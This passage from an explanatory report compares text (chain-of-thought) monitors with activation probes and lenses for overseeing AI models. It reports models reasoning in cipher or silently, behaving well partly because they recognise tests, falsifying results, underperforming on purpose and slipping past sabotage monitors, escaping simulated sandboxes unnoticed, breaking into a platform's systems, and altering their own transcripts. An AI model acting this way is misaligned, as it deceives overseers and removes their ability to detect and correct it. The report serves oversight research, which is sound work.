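1. At each token, they took the word that the lens ranked highest at layer 58, where it worked best, and dropped repeated words.

2. A small language model turned the resulting list into readable English without knowing the cipher.

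3. A larger model compared the result with the true trace and graded the match.

The graded translations were much better at layer 58 than at layer 40, and keeping only the lens's high-confidence words improved them further. The model evidently still represented the next word in English partway through the network while it was writing in cipher.

Fang and Marks acknowledge that their experiment favoured the method. They taught the model the cipher by slightly adjusting its weights on translated English, which probably left most of its English representations in place. They also left the output matrix, which the lens relies on, unchanged. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word by word.

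Han and colleagues object to answer probes because activations often reveal only the next words. That is not a problem here, because the next words are what the overseer wants. But for the same reason, the method recovers only what the model wrote in code, not reasoning it left out.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic addressed silent reasoning in work on what they call a "global workspace" in Claude. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small shared channel makes some information available to many specialised systems. They used a lens that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to write that word at some *later* point. At any moment, the lens lists words that the model could use but may never write.

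When researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". They also tested whether such words affect the answer. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model normally answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" before it answers. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed the answer to 6. Removing the most active patterns throughout reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero, but the model could still write fluently.

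These interventions show that the model uses the information the lens reads, which makes the evidence stronger than it is for most probes. In a staged scenario meant to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything for a text monitor to read. Suppressing patterns of this kind led the model to threaten blackmail in some runs, which it otherwise never did. The model's good behaviour in the test therefore depended partly on recognising that it was a test.

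The lens has limits as a monitor. Each pattern corresponds to a single word, so a plan that takes a sentence to express may appear only as fragments. The patterns also account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the rest might matter too. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed falsified results into a file, but a monitor reading the model's actions could also have noticed the edit. Before relying on such words, an overseer would need to know how often they appear when nothing is wrong.

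### What monitors read in practice

Monitors still mainly read text. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is typically another frontier model that reviews both actions and reasoning text.

As of October 2026, OpenAI's internal monitoring system used activation probes and a model-based reviewer, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a response by people. This order makes sense given the base-rate problem, since a probe that takes little compute can be useful despite many false alarms if a more careful check follows. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system.

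Probes don't seem to have replaced the trace, however. Pachocki and colleagues write in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that monitoring could use actions or activations, but that OpenAI has so far also relied on the chain of thought. They studied how well models reason without a trace and how well they control what a trace contains. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over the trace. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

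GPT-6 Astra fits that expectation. OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its trace. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect misaligned behaviour. The company was therefore investigating alternatives, including activation-based methods.

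In an AISI test described by 凤凰网, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can do) while a monitor checked only their actions, not the trace or the activations. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. For an unreleased model code-named DERWENT, the figure was 32%.

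The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in at most about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The test is a good reason to monitor more than actions, but it doesn't show whether the trace or a probe would have exposed the escapes.

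AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their traces. Newer models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute considers monitoring useful for now but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Choosing between text and activations

The strongest argument for monitoring text is that people can read it. A reviewer can quote a suspicious passage, compare it with what the agent did and dismiss the alert if there is an innocent explanation. A probe's alert is a number attached to a passage, and someone still has to work out what it means. A text monitor can also look for a new kind of misconduct as soon as someone describes it, while a probe needs labelled examples, and probably new ones after the model's next round of training.

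Text is also easier to store than activations. A 20,000-token trace takes up roughly 80 kilobytes. The activations for the same trace in the smaller gpt-oss model, at two bytes per number, take up about 2.8 gigabytes, or 115 megabytes for a single layer. An overseer can recompute the activations by running the model on the saved text, but this requires access to the model's weights.

This limitation mattered in practice after July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR could not query the main model involved, and its report doesn't mention activations. By OpenAI's account, its current CoT monitor would have alerted the security team more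 than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. If that is right, the case for text monitors is stronger than the incident might suggest, because nobody had tried one.

The incident also shows that agents can tamper with text transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. It could not rule out having missed better ones. Editing a log doesn't change the activations the agent had while working, so this kind of tampering would be less effective against a probe that runs at the same time as the model. The probe would still need to keep its records somewhere the agent can't reach.

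Text monitors cost little to set up but can be expensive to run. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR spent roughly $400,000 on language-model analysis of the incident, and some of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A linear probe adds very little computation to running a model, because the model computes the activations anyway. In the smaller gpt-oss model, each probe reading takes 2,880 multiplications, compared with the billions the model needs to process the token. Developers can therefore run a probe on everything the model processes, even if their budget covers a careful reader for only a fraction of it.

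In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of AISI described oversight as fairly decent. In Taylor's personal view, CoT monitoring or a model's own admissions could usually expose deliberate misbehaviour, and methods that use a model's internals could usually find hidden goals that researchers had planted. The second claim is more encouraging for probes, although planted goals are probably easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

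A developer that already has both the trace and the weights needs to know whether a probe catches cases that the text monitor misses. A high AUROC doesn't show this, because the probe and the monitor might catch the same easy cases. A better test would fix the number of alerts at what reviewers can handle, then compare a text monitor combined with a probe against the same monitor combined with a second text monitor. The test set should include misconduct with an innocent-looking trace and honest work with a trace that mentions cheating.
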